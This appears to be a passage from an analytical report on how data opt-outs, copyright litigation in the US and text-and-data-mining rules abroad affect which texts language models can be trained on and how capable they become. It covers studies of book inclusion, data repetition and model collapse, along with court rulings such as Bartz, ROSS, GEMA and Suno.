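General tests can miss the effect of losing a particular source. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested commercial models on 12,916 books, about half of them from the pirated Books3 collection. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, blanked out a name in each passage and asked the models to supply it. A model trained on the book is much more likely to supply the right name than one that wasn't.

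Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, since the books that people pirate may also be the ones they discuss online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on publication year, because Books3 contains far more books from some years than from others, with a peak between 2011 and 2014. They estimated the effect using only the differences in books' chance of inclusion that publication year explains. This method is sound as long as the year doesn't affect the models' knowledge in some other way. Controlling for the number of reviews and ratings barely changed the results.

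Inclusion raised the share of correct names by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o. These are relative gains of 23 and 21 per cent, because the models got only 11 or 12 per cent of the names right to begin with. For Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gains were 1.0 to 1.3 points, or 7 to 9 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama didn't benefit, which again suggests that the value of a source depends on the size of the model. The researchers got the full text of the test books from another pirate library, LibGen, so a developer that had copied LibGen would have had both groups of books, which might explain some of the smaller effects.

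The benefit was greatest for books with few reviews. It was negative for books with more than a thousand, which Jia and Nagaraj find puzzling. Their explanation for the general trend is plausible: a model can learn about a famous novel from summaries, reviews and quotations, but may have no substitute for the text of an obscure one.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who writes about copyright, objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that Jia and Nagaraj took a test earlier researchers had used to detect memorisation and relabelled it as a measure of performance. Filling in a name from a novel has little to do with translating, summarising or following instructions. Sag is right about what the test measures, and Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that it is narrow. Their result is still good evidence that a model knows less about a particular book when it hasn't been trained on its text, unless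 the book is famous.

### Making the remaining text go further

A developer that is short of text can read the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models on different mixtures of new and repeated text and fitted a formula for what the repetition is worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

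D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where R* is a constant that they estimate at about 15. The first term is the first reading. The second grows with each repetition, but by less each time.

With 100 billion unique tokens and 4 passes, R is 3 and D′ is 100 + 1,500 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 372 billion. That is 93 per cent of what 400 billion new tokens would give. With 40 passes, the model trains on 4,000 billion tokens, R is 39 and D′ is about 1,490 billion. Ten times as much computing therefore gives four times as much effective data. The fortieth pass adds only about 8 billion tokens' worth. However long training continues, D′ can't exceed U · (1 + R*), which here is 1,600 billion.

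A few passes over the same text are therefore almost as good as new text, so developers can easily make up for moderate restrictions. If a developer loses half its corpus, training twice on the other half restores nearly all the effective volume. The constant of 15 is also specific to one way of training. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same framework to compare ordinary next-token models with diffusion models, which learn to restore blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text. It finds that diffusion models benefit more from repeated data.

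Training on rephrased text can work better than repeating the original. A language model rewrites each document in other words or another format. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared the two approaches using an early version of the Kimi K2 model and a test of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8 per cent correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 per cent after ten passes over one rephrased version, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over ten different rephrasings. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that the rewriting model adds, in which case the method also depends on that model's training data.

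More computing power can also replace text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and tested how good a model could get with unlimited computing power. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made results worse, because the model began to memorise. They prevented this with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the parameters towards zero, at about 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the combined method would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline to reach the same result. They could also distil the group of models into one model an eighth of the group's size and keep 83 per cent of the benefit from averaging.

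The experiment used about 1/165,000 as much text as the larger DeepSeek-V4 was trained on. The researchers project that the advantage would persist with more data, but extrapolating that far is uncertain. If the advantage does persist, restricting text would mainly hurt developers that are also short of chips.

### Will the text run out anyway?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that public text could run out between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. The forecast period has begun, but the corpora of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, among the largest that developers have disclosed, are still far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. The leading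 American companies don't publish the size of theirs.

Opt-outs on the present scale make little difference to this timetable. If training corpora doubled in size every year, losing 8 per cent of the stock of text would make it run out about six weeks sooner, and losing a third, seven months sooner. The uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than either change.

Model collapse is the more serious objection to the idea that developers can replace missing text with model-generated text. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The text got steadily worse. Rare material disappears first, and random sampling alone can remove it. If a model includes a fact in one document in a million on average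 and writes a million documents, the chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. In that case, the next model can't learn the fact from those documents.

Model collapse depends on discarding the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, the damage was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that errors stopped growing when each generation's output accumulated alongside the original data. Developers have no reason to discard the text they already hold, so collapse is mostly a danger for newcomers that must gather text from a web full of machine writing. Rephrasing is also safer than free generation, because every rewritten document starts from a real one.

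### Which losses are hard to make up

The experiments suggest that most restrictions do little harm to a model's general language ability. That ability depends on a lot of varied text, and developers can get more out of the text they have by repeating it, rephrasing it or using more computing power. A general loss becomes likely only when a rule removes most of the web, as an open-licence rule does, and even then common sense suffers more than school knowledge.

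None of these methods can supply a fact that the remaining text doesn't contain. A restriction can therefore cause a more lasting loss of knowledge recorded in few places, such as the plot of a little-read book. The loss is greatest for large models, because small ones don't retain such details anyway. As Jia and Nagaraj argue, an owner of unusual material therefore has more bargaining power than the size of the archive would suggest.

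Developers have less text to spare in small languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered for quality only in the 20 languages with the most text, because the amount available drops so quickly after that. If a language has a billion tokens online, the formula for repetition caps their value at that of 16 billion new tokens, however many times a model trains on them. A model can transfer some grammar and reasoning from other languages, but not local facts that are recorded only in that language. A few large sites may hold much of the text in such a language, in which case their refusal would matter far more than a similar refusal in English.

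In specialised fields, the loss of capability depends on how much of the literature is open. The Common Pile models did well on scientific questions because many researchers publish under open licences. Fan and colleagues found a small gap in medicine, where some large publishers and health sites block crawlers. Neither experiment tested expert work, where a missing journal might matter more than in a multiple-choice exam.

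Recent events are the one subject that old copies can't cover. Removing news sites did no measurable harm to the small models, but those models were trained on years of crawls in which other sites had already repeated the news. A developer that loses access to new reporting has to wait for others to repeat it, or let its model look up pages when a user asks. The developer can't easily replace paywalled reporting that nobody else repeats.

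## Does copyright litigation in the United States restrict training data?

A website's refusal has little force unless a court enforces it, and in the United States authors and publishers mostly rely on copyright law. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and a developer must copy a text to train on it. Developers argue that their copying is fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges accepted that defence for training on books in two cases and rejected it in a third, which concerned a legal search engine. None of the three decisions required a developer to remove anything from a large language model.

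### Four factors and four acts

The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh at least four factors together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth fair use factors usually decide a case. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new for a different purpose instead of replacing the original. Under the fourth, they ask whether the use takes buyers away from the original. Both sides in the AI cases argue over *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2015 that Google could scan whole books to build a search engine that showed users short snippets. That decision binds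 the New York judge hearing the cases against OpenAI.

A developer may infringe copyright when it acquires a copy of a work, keeps the copy or trains on it, or when its model produces something that closely resembles the original. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI cases, the US Department of Justice urges judges to analyse each use separately. On that view, what a chatbot might produce has no bearing on whether the training was fair use. For pirated books, OpenAI (2026) instead treats the acts together, describing its downloading as "part of a single transformative use".

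Rules about these four acts affect capability differently. A ban on training would keep the text out of the model. A rule against piracy still lets the developer get the same text another way. A developer can satisfy a rule about outputs by filtering what the finished model produces, but the model has still learned from the text.

### The two rulings on books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco held that training a language model on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had bought and scanned print books and had also downloaded books from pirate sites. Alsup allowed Anthropic's scanning of the books it had bought, but not the pirated copies it had gathered into a central library, and he ordered a trial on those copies.

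Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the settlement comes to about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, which implies roughly 500,000 works. The authors gave up only their claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025, and none about what the models produce, so the settlement doesn't give Anthropic a licence to use the books in future.

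Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the Llama models. Like Alsup, he found the training highly transformative, but he disagreed about market harm. He reasoned that a model trained on books can help people flood the market with competing books, and that this should count as harm even if none of the new books resembles an old one. Lawyers call this the market-dilution theory. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. He limited the result to those thirteen authors and wrote that developers will generally need to pay for the books they train on.

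The US Department of Justice calls the dilution theory "deeply flawed". Copyright protects expression but not genres, so in the department's view a new romance novel that copies nothing from an old one does no harm that the law recognises. The department gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that if training and writing were a single use, she would have owed Hemingway damages every time she published. Chhabria would reply that a language model could perhaps flood the market for fiction, which one writer who learns from Hemingway can't do. He acknowledged, though, that no case had previously been decided on this kind of dilution.

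Market dilution is also hard to trace to any one book. The experiments on withheld text suggest that a model would write about as well without a given novel, so competing books would probably flood the market anyway, and a single author has little harm to prove. Judges can instead ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, but then the plaintiffs need evidence about a whole market as well as their own sales.

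### The legal search engine

In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided with the rights holder. The case concerns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), Thomson Reuters declined to license its content for this.

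ROSS then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. The writers turned headnotes into legal questions and paired each question with passages from opinions. According to a summary on Mondaq, they labelled each passage by how well it answered the question, and ROSS's system learned from those labels. The system never showed users the headnotes. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, revised his earlier decision and ruled mostly for Thomson Reuters in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025). On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling, which covered 2,243 headnotes.

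The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and ROSS meant its product to replace Westlaw. The second factor favoured ROSS, since headnotes are more factual than creative. On the third factor, ROSS Intelligence (2025) had pointed out that it used only 0.076 per cent of the more than 28 million headnotes on Westlaw, but the court treated each headnote as a separate work and found that ROSS had copied entire works. The fourth factor also went against ROSS, because it was building a rival to Westlaw and had deprived Thomson Reuters of the chance to license the headnotes as training data.

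ROSS compared itself to software firms that copy a competitor's code because they have no other way to reach the unprotected parts they need to make a compatible product. The court replied that ROSS could have worked from the opinions themselves, which were free, and had chosen the headnotes because they were easier to use. The National Law Review quotes the court's conclusion: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

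This reasoning makes copyright a poor tool for limiting capability. ROSS lost partly because it had a substitute for the headnotes. A developer with no substitute would lose more capability without the text, but would also have a stronger defense for copying it. The court didn't say whether that defense would be enough.

The court also didn't decide anything about large language models. In footnote 7, it noted that the Justice Department's concerns about the models in *Bartz* and the OpenAI cases didn't apply to ROSS's system because that system, unlike those models, can't generate original expression. The footnote suggests that developers of generative models will do better than ROSS on the first fair use factor.

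### Do lost licence fees count as harm?

Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that the court's finding about licences conflicts with both California rulings. Alsup had assumed that a market for licensing books as training data could develop, but held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to it. Chhabria thought it irrelevant whether such a market exists. The Third Circuit found that the market for headnotes as training data was "rapidly developing" and counted the loss against ROSS. Thomson Reuters had never licensed its headnotes for this purpose, but the court considered it sufficient that the company trained its own AI products on them.

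Chhabria objects that counting lost licensing fees as harm is circular. A developer owes a fee only if it needs permission, which is what the judge has to decide. If the unpaid fee counts as harm, every unlicensed use harms the owner, and the fourth factor can never favour the user.

The Third Circuit didn't address circularity. Baker Botts, a law firm, suggests that the decisions may still be compatible if courts start with the first factor. Lost licensing fees would then not count when a judge finds the training transformative, as both California judges did, but could decide the fourth factor when the use is barely transformative, as with ROSS. This is a sensible way to reconcile the cases, but no court has adopted it, and Chhabria's objection seems to apply just as well to a use that isn't transformative.

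Licensing deals don't fully answer the objection either. Publishers cite them as proof that a market exists, but the price may also cover access to live or paywalled articles, or include a premium for avoiding a lawsuit. Developers also have a reason to avoid these deals, since each one may become evidence that an unpaid author suffered a loss, which can weaken the developer's defence against other rights holders.

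### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major ruling should come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a dozen or more suits by authors, newspapers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the plaintiffs asked him for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide without a trial where the important facts aren't in dispute. The authors' case covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from the pirate library LibGen, but says it trained no other model in the case on LibGen downloads.

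MLex's *OpenAI built models on 'mass piracy' posing 'existential threat'* (2026) reports that the authors accuse OpenAI of "mass piracy" and see its models as a threat to the existence of book authors and publishers. To show the value of authors' work, the Authors Guild quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that models depend on "the vast lineage of human mastery recorded in bytes". The news publishers object that OpenAI copied their journalism without a licence to build products that compete with it, and they say it copied 10.8 million of their articles.

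OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues against the publishers that nobody owns facts, grammar or style, and that pretraining extracts patterns and facts from articles written to engage human readers. OpenAI got many of those articles from Common Crawl. OpenAI also denies that chatbots replace newspapers. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying from the publishers' works, a rate of 0.00012 per cent. In the authors' case, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007 per cent.

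The plaintiffs' numbers look very different because they measure how much text can be extracted from the model, while conversation logs measure how often ordinary users receive copied text. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' expert extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books. The logs are better evidence about lost sales, but the extraction tests bear more on whether a model contains copies, which could matter to what a court may order.

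Microsoft told the court that print sales of 125 of the authors' older books declined more slowly after ChatGPT and its own Copilot appeared than before. This is weak evidence against dilution, because an old book's sales may level off with age anyway. But it makes it harder for these authors to show that they have already lost money.

The US Department of Justice has sided with OpenAI. It defends training as transformative and argues that if developers had to buy licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies with huge archives. It also argues that American firms would fall behind competitors in countries that don't consistently respect US intellectual property. The department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be workable. Its filing doesn't bind Stein. Weld (2026), in *Dems Say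 DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter*, reports that several Democratic lawmakers have accused the department of not following proper procedure.

Stein also accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). One, from a foundation and a talent agency, argues that training licences are practical. Library associations and digital rights groups back OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Wikimedia considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

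Stein could similarly treat the downloading and the training as separate acts. Law360 reported that he let the authors pursue a separate claim over the downloading of their books, so he might find the training lawful and still hold OpenAI liable for the piracy. The written arguments in the authors' case were complete by 24 November 2026, and the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) said that the court would schedule a hearing next.

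### Do the remedies reach the model?

An author who wins a copyright suit can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss. For works registered in time, these normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The $3,000 per work in the *Bartz* settlement is four times the usual minimum. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement didn't require it to delete or retrain any model, so it had no direct effect on what Claude can do.

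The Copyright Act lets a judge forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies and the items used to make them. In its original complaint, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. To have the models destroyed, it would probably have to persuade the judge that their parameters hold copies of its articles, or that the models are devices for making such copies. The US Department of Justice argues that a "tiny sliver" of copied outputs couldn't justify a remedy that stops training or threatens massive liability for it.

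Even an order to destroy models might come too late to limit OpenAI's capability. The authors' case covers seven models, and OpenAI has since released others outside it. The company would lose old products but not the methods it learned while building them. An order could do much more damage if it covered later models trained on the same data, because the only reliable way to remove a book's influence is to retrain the model without it.

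The ROSS case shows that litigation can help put a smaller company out of business. ROSS no longer operates, and its product is gone. The trial court has yet to decide damages, but no award can affect the capability of a product that no longer exists.

### A ban, a price or a rule about copies

For general-purpose language models, *Bartz* mostly restricts how developers acquire copies. A developer can buy a published book and scan it, and the author can't stop the sale of a used copy. If a print copy costs $20, half a million books cost $10 million before scanning, which is less than one per cent of the settlement. Under this ruling, rights holders therefore have very little ability to keep published books out of training data. Unpublished or subscription-only text is easier to withhold, because a developer can't simply buy a copy.

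Web pages fit the rule less well, since a crawler doesn't buy anything. For its browsing tool, OpenAI argues that sites which didn't opt out gave it an implied licence to read their pages. This gives refusals some legal weight, because the argument doesn't cover sites that did opt out. But OpenAI also claims fair use, which needs no licence. If Stein accepts that claim for pretraining, a robots.txt refusal may have no more legal force against training than it does now.

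The *Bartz* settlement also set a price for past piracy, though not for training in general. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in the settlement amount, $1.5 billion, in about 11 days. Such a company could tolerate that cost, and the defendant in *Bartz* paid only after it had used the books. At the same rate per book, a start-up with $20 million could pay for fewer than 7,000 books.

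The possible cost of losing a case adds to the newcomer's disadvantage. If the publishers in the OpenAI case won the minimum of $750 for each of their 10.8 million articles, the damages would total $8.1 billion. The total could be far lower, because all the parts of a compilation count as one work for these damages under the Copyright Act. Still, a small developer that can't accept even a modest risk of such a loss may have to train only on openly licensed text, which is too scarce for training at today's scale.

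*ROSS* comes closest to a ban. Thomson Reuters refused a licence, kept the headnotes for its own AI products and won its case against ROSS, a competitor that copied them anyway. The owner of a specialised database can therefore stop a direct rival from training on it, at least in the Third Circuit (Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands). Competitors may still train on the public material on which the database is based, as the court said ROSS should have done.

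If Stein accepts the dilution theory or counts lost licence fees, developers within his court's reach would have to pay for text that they can now use once they have a lawful copy. Owners could also refuse to license their text, which could limit capability where that text has no substitute. But a developer that can afford the fees and finds willing sellers would go on training much as before.

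## Do text-and-data-mining rules in other countries restrict training data?

An American developer may not learn whether its copying was fair use until a judge rules years later. Many other countries settle more of the question in advance with a text-and-data-mining (TDM) exception to copyright, which lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission, under stated conditions. The European Union's exception for commercial mining lets copyright owners opt out, while Japan's and Singapore's exceptions do not. Because developers can choose where to train, the EU's stricter rule limits capability only if it also applies to models trained elsewhere.

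### The European Union's two exceptions

The EU has two exceptions for text and data mining, both in its 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Article 3 lets universities, museums and similar institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining for any purpose, as long as they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out by reserving the right to mine the work. A company that meets these conditions owes the owner nothing. If the owner has opted out, the company needs a licence.

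It is not obvious that training a chatbot counts as mining. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. That describes pretraining fairly well, but the European Copyright Society (2025) points out that legislators adopted the exceptions before the public had generative AI tools. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is considering the question in *Like Company v Google*. A Hungarian website operator accuses Google of training its Gemini models on the operator's articles and repeating them in Gemini's answers. The example in the case is an article about a plan to put dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE*.

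On 3 November 2026, the court's adviser on the case, Maciej Szpunar, advised it not to answer the questions about training, since there is no evidence that Google trained on these articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He still gave a provisional answer. According to the summary in Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Article 4 in principle permits training on protected works if the developer meets its conditions, although exceptional cases may need separate assessment. The condition of lawful access rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). A developer that took its books from a pirate library would therefore fall outside the exception even if no author had opted out.

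Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the court, but the judges follow most such opinions (Landauro and Foo, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026). Rzeczpospolita expects a judgment in 2027. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) objects that publishers can't enforce their rights without knowing what developers used, and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that their work wasn't used. Like Company, for example, has a right to opt out but can't show whether Google trained on its articles.

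### What counts as an opt-out

Under Article 4, owners must reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for material online. Courts have disagreed about whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms of service is enough. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that it was not, in a case about a service that reused publishers' news feeds. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that the court required metadata, tags or other technical means.

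The leading German case is *Kneschke v. LAION*. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the LAION-5B list of image links, for downloading one of his pictures while building a dataset. The picture was on a stock agency's site whose terms forbade automated downloading. Both Hamburg courts ruled for LAION under the research exception, but Hannes Snellman's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training* explains that they differed on opt-outs. The lower court suggested that an opt-out in plain language could be machine-readable if existing technology could detect it. In December 2025 the appeal court required an opt-out that machines can interpret, and found that Kneschke hadn't shown that the agency's terms met this standard in 2021. Its reasoning covered only the steps before training. The law firm Garrigues considers the practical test to be whether software can detect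 the opt-out and act on it without human interpretation.

The result of that test depends on the date, because current language models can reliably understand a page of legal terms, which software in 2021 couldn't do. For this reason, according to the European Publishers Council, Szpunar's reasoning supports recognising clear reservations in a site's terms. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restrict many times as much web text as robots.txt does. Many of those terms would fail as reservations because they forbid something other than mining. Even so, a ruling that plain language is enough could require developers to leave out several times as much text.

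Even a clear format for opt-outs doesn't make clear what the owner has refused. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* argues that opt-outs need a common vocabulary to work across different standards and terms of use. Article 4 also lets developers keep copies for as long as mining requires, but it doesn't say what should happen to them if the owner opts out later.

### A duty that follows the model to market

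EU legislators tried to extend the opt-out to training abroad through the AI Act of 2024. Article 53 obliges companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this duty wherever the training took place. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that the aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules.

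The legal basis for applying EU opt-outs to training done abroad is shaky. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where training happens governs the training. If a company ignores a French site's opt-out while training in Texas, it may have broken no EU copyright rule, and it's unclear what a policy of complying with EU copyright then requires. A recital can guide interpretation but can't create a duty by itself. One solution is to read Article 53 of the AI Act as a product rule that makes respecting opt-outs a condition of selling in Europe, whether or not ignoring them infringed copyright. The wording allows this reading, and under any other the duty would have little effect on foreign developers, but the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on it.

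The European Commission enforces the copyright duty, and copyright owners can't sue for damages under it. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, according to *Kneschke vs. LAION* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. No fine or withdrawal over the duty is publicly known.

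### Is the model itself a copy?

A copyright owner can more easily bring a claim over a model trained abroad if the model contains a copy of the work, because selling the model then involves copying the work where the sale takes place. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other about whether a model contains such a copy.

The Munich case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce large parts of the lyrics when simply asked for them. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of them, even if the models stored them only as probability values. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the judges rejected the TDM defence because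 the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model. They barred further copying and held OpenAI liable for damages. OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026), the company argues that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies of their training data that anyone could simply retrieve.

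If the ruling stands, it will restrict memorisation much more than learning. A developer could still train on a song, as long as nobody can get the lyrics back out. A filter on the chatbot's answers might not be enough, since the copy would remain in the parameters. But memorisation is easy to reduce during training, for example by skipping a small share of the tokens, as the developers of the Swiss Apertus models did.

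Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on Getty's photographs. Stability didn't deny copying the photographs but said it had done so outside the United Kingdom. Getty tried to prove that some of the work took place in the UK, where some of Stability's staff worked, but incomplete records made this difficult. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* recounts how Stability's witnesses testified that all training ran on cloud servers abroad, which left Getty little choice but to drop the claim. Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025 but let Getty appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

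### Permission, payment and unfinished reform

Japan's law is among the most permissive for developers. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including companies, use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that doesn't involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Owners can't opt out. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. In guidance from 2024, the Japanese government gave the example of a database that its owner sells for analysis, where copying it for training would destroy its market. Under the same guidance, the exception may not protect developers who train a model in order to reproduce a particular work's expression.

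Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 also permits commercial copying for computational data analysis, and a contract can't take that right away. But the developer needs lawful access to the work, and bypassing a paywall doesn't count. Copyright owners in Singapore can therefore restrict copying with an access barrier such as a paywall but not with a request alone, while owners in the EU can rely on either.

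The United Kingdom is stricter than any of these because its text-and-data-mining exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's, which artists and publishers opposed. A 2025 act of Parliament required ministers to report on the subject but left the exception unchanged. British law restricts training in the UK but, as long as the *Getty* ruling stands, allows the import of models trained on the same works abroad.

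Other proposals would replace the owner's right to refuse with a right to payment. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's government proposed a compulsory licence for training on any work that a developer can lawfully access. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it. The European Copyright Society has also urged the European Commission to look for ways to pay authors. Schemes like India's could do more for authors' income than an opt-out, which earns nothing unless the developer then offers to pay. But they would be useless for controlling capability, because owners could no longer withhold their text.

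China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and respect intellectual property. The country's best-known court decisions deal mainly with what models produce. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but declined to order the removal of training data because the website had not trained the model itself. Courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping users share a small add-on model that drew the same character, but were more lenient about using works as training data. Neither decision prevents a Chinese developer from training a general model on copyrighted text.

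### Training in Japan, selling in Germany

Suppose a company crawls German news sites from Japan, ignores their opt-outs, trains a language model there and sells access to it in Germany. Different laws apply to each stage. According to Poesen (2025), in *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, the EU's starting position is that the law of the country where training takes place governs the first stage.

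| What the company does | Law | Who can act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies articles in Japan to train | Japanese copyright law | Publisher | Article 30-4 probably protects the company |
| Sells the model without a policy of respecting opt-outs | EU AI Act | European Commission | Fine or withdrawal, if the duty reaches foreign training |
| Offers a model that has memorised articles | German copyright law | Publisher | Injunction and damages, if the Munich approach survives appeal |
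| Gives answers that recognisably reproduce articles | German copyright law | Publisher | Injunction and damages |

The publisher can't win a lawsuit over the training itself. It has a claim only if it can extract its articles from the model, and most articles in a large corpus can't be extracted. Only the Commission can penalise the company simply for ignoring the opt-out.

In a second case, on 31 July 2026, the same Munich regional court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company that generates music, over six songs. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in its model and offering that model in Germany. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling to find liability for training done entirely outside the EU.

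German courts can't normally hear a claim about copying in America, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that the judges in the Suno case relied on a German statute that lets collecting societies bring all their claims against an infringer in one court. They applied American law to the American training and rejected Suno's fair use defence. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Throwing comity to the wind, German court rules that U.S. company Suno* (2026) attacks the court for reaching beyond Germany's borders. In Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm*, Suno says that the court misunderstood both its technology and US law, and that it may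 appeal.

The *Suno* ruling would probably not help the German publisher in the example. A publisher suing alone can't use the special rule for collecting societies. A collecting society could, but the court would have to apply Japanese law to training in Japan, just as it applied American law to Suno, and Article 30-4 would probably permit the training and defeat the claim.

### Do strict rules only move training elsewhere?

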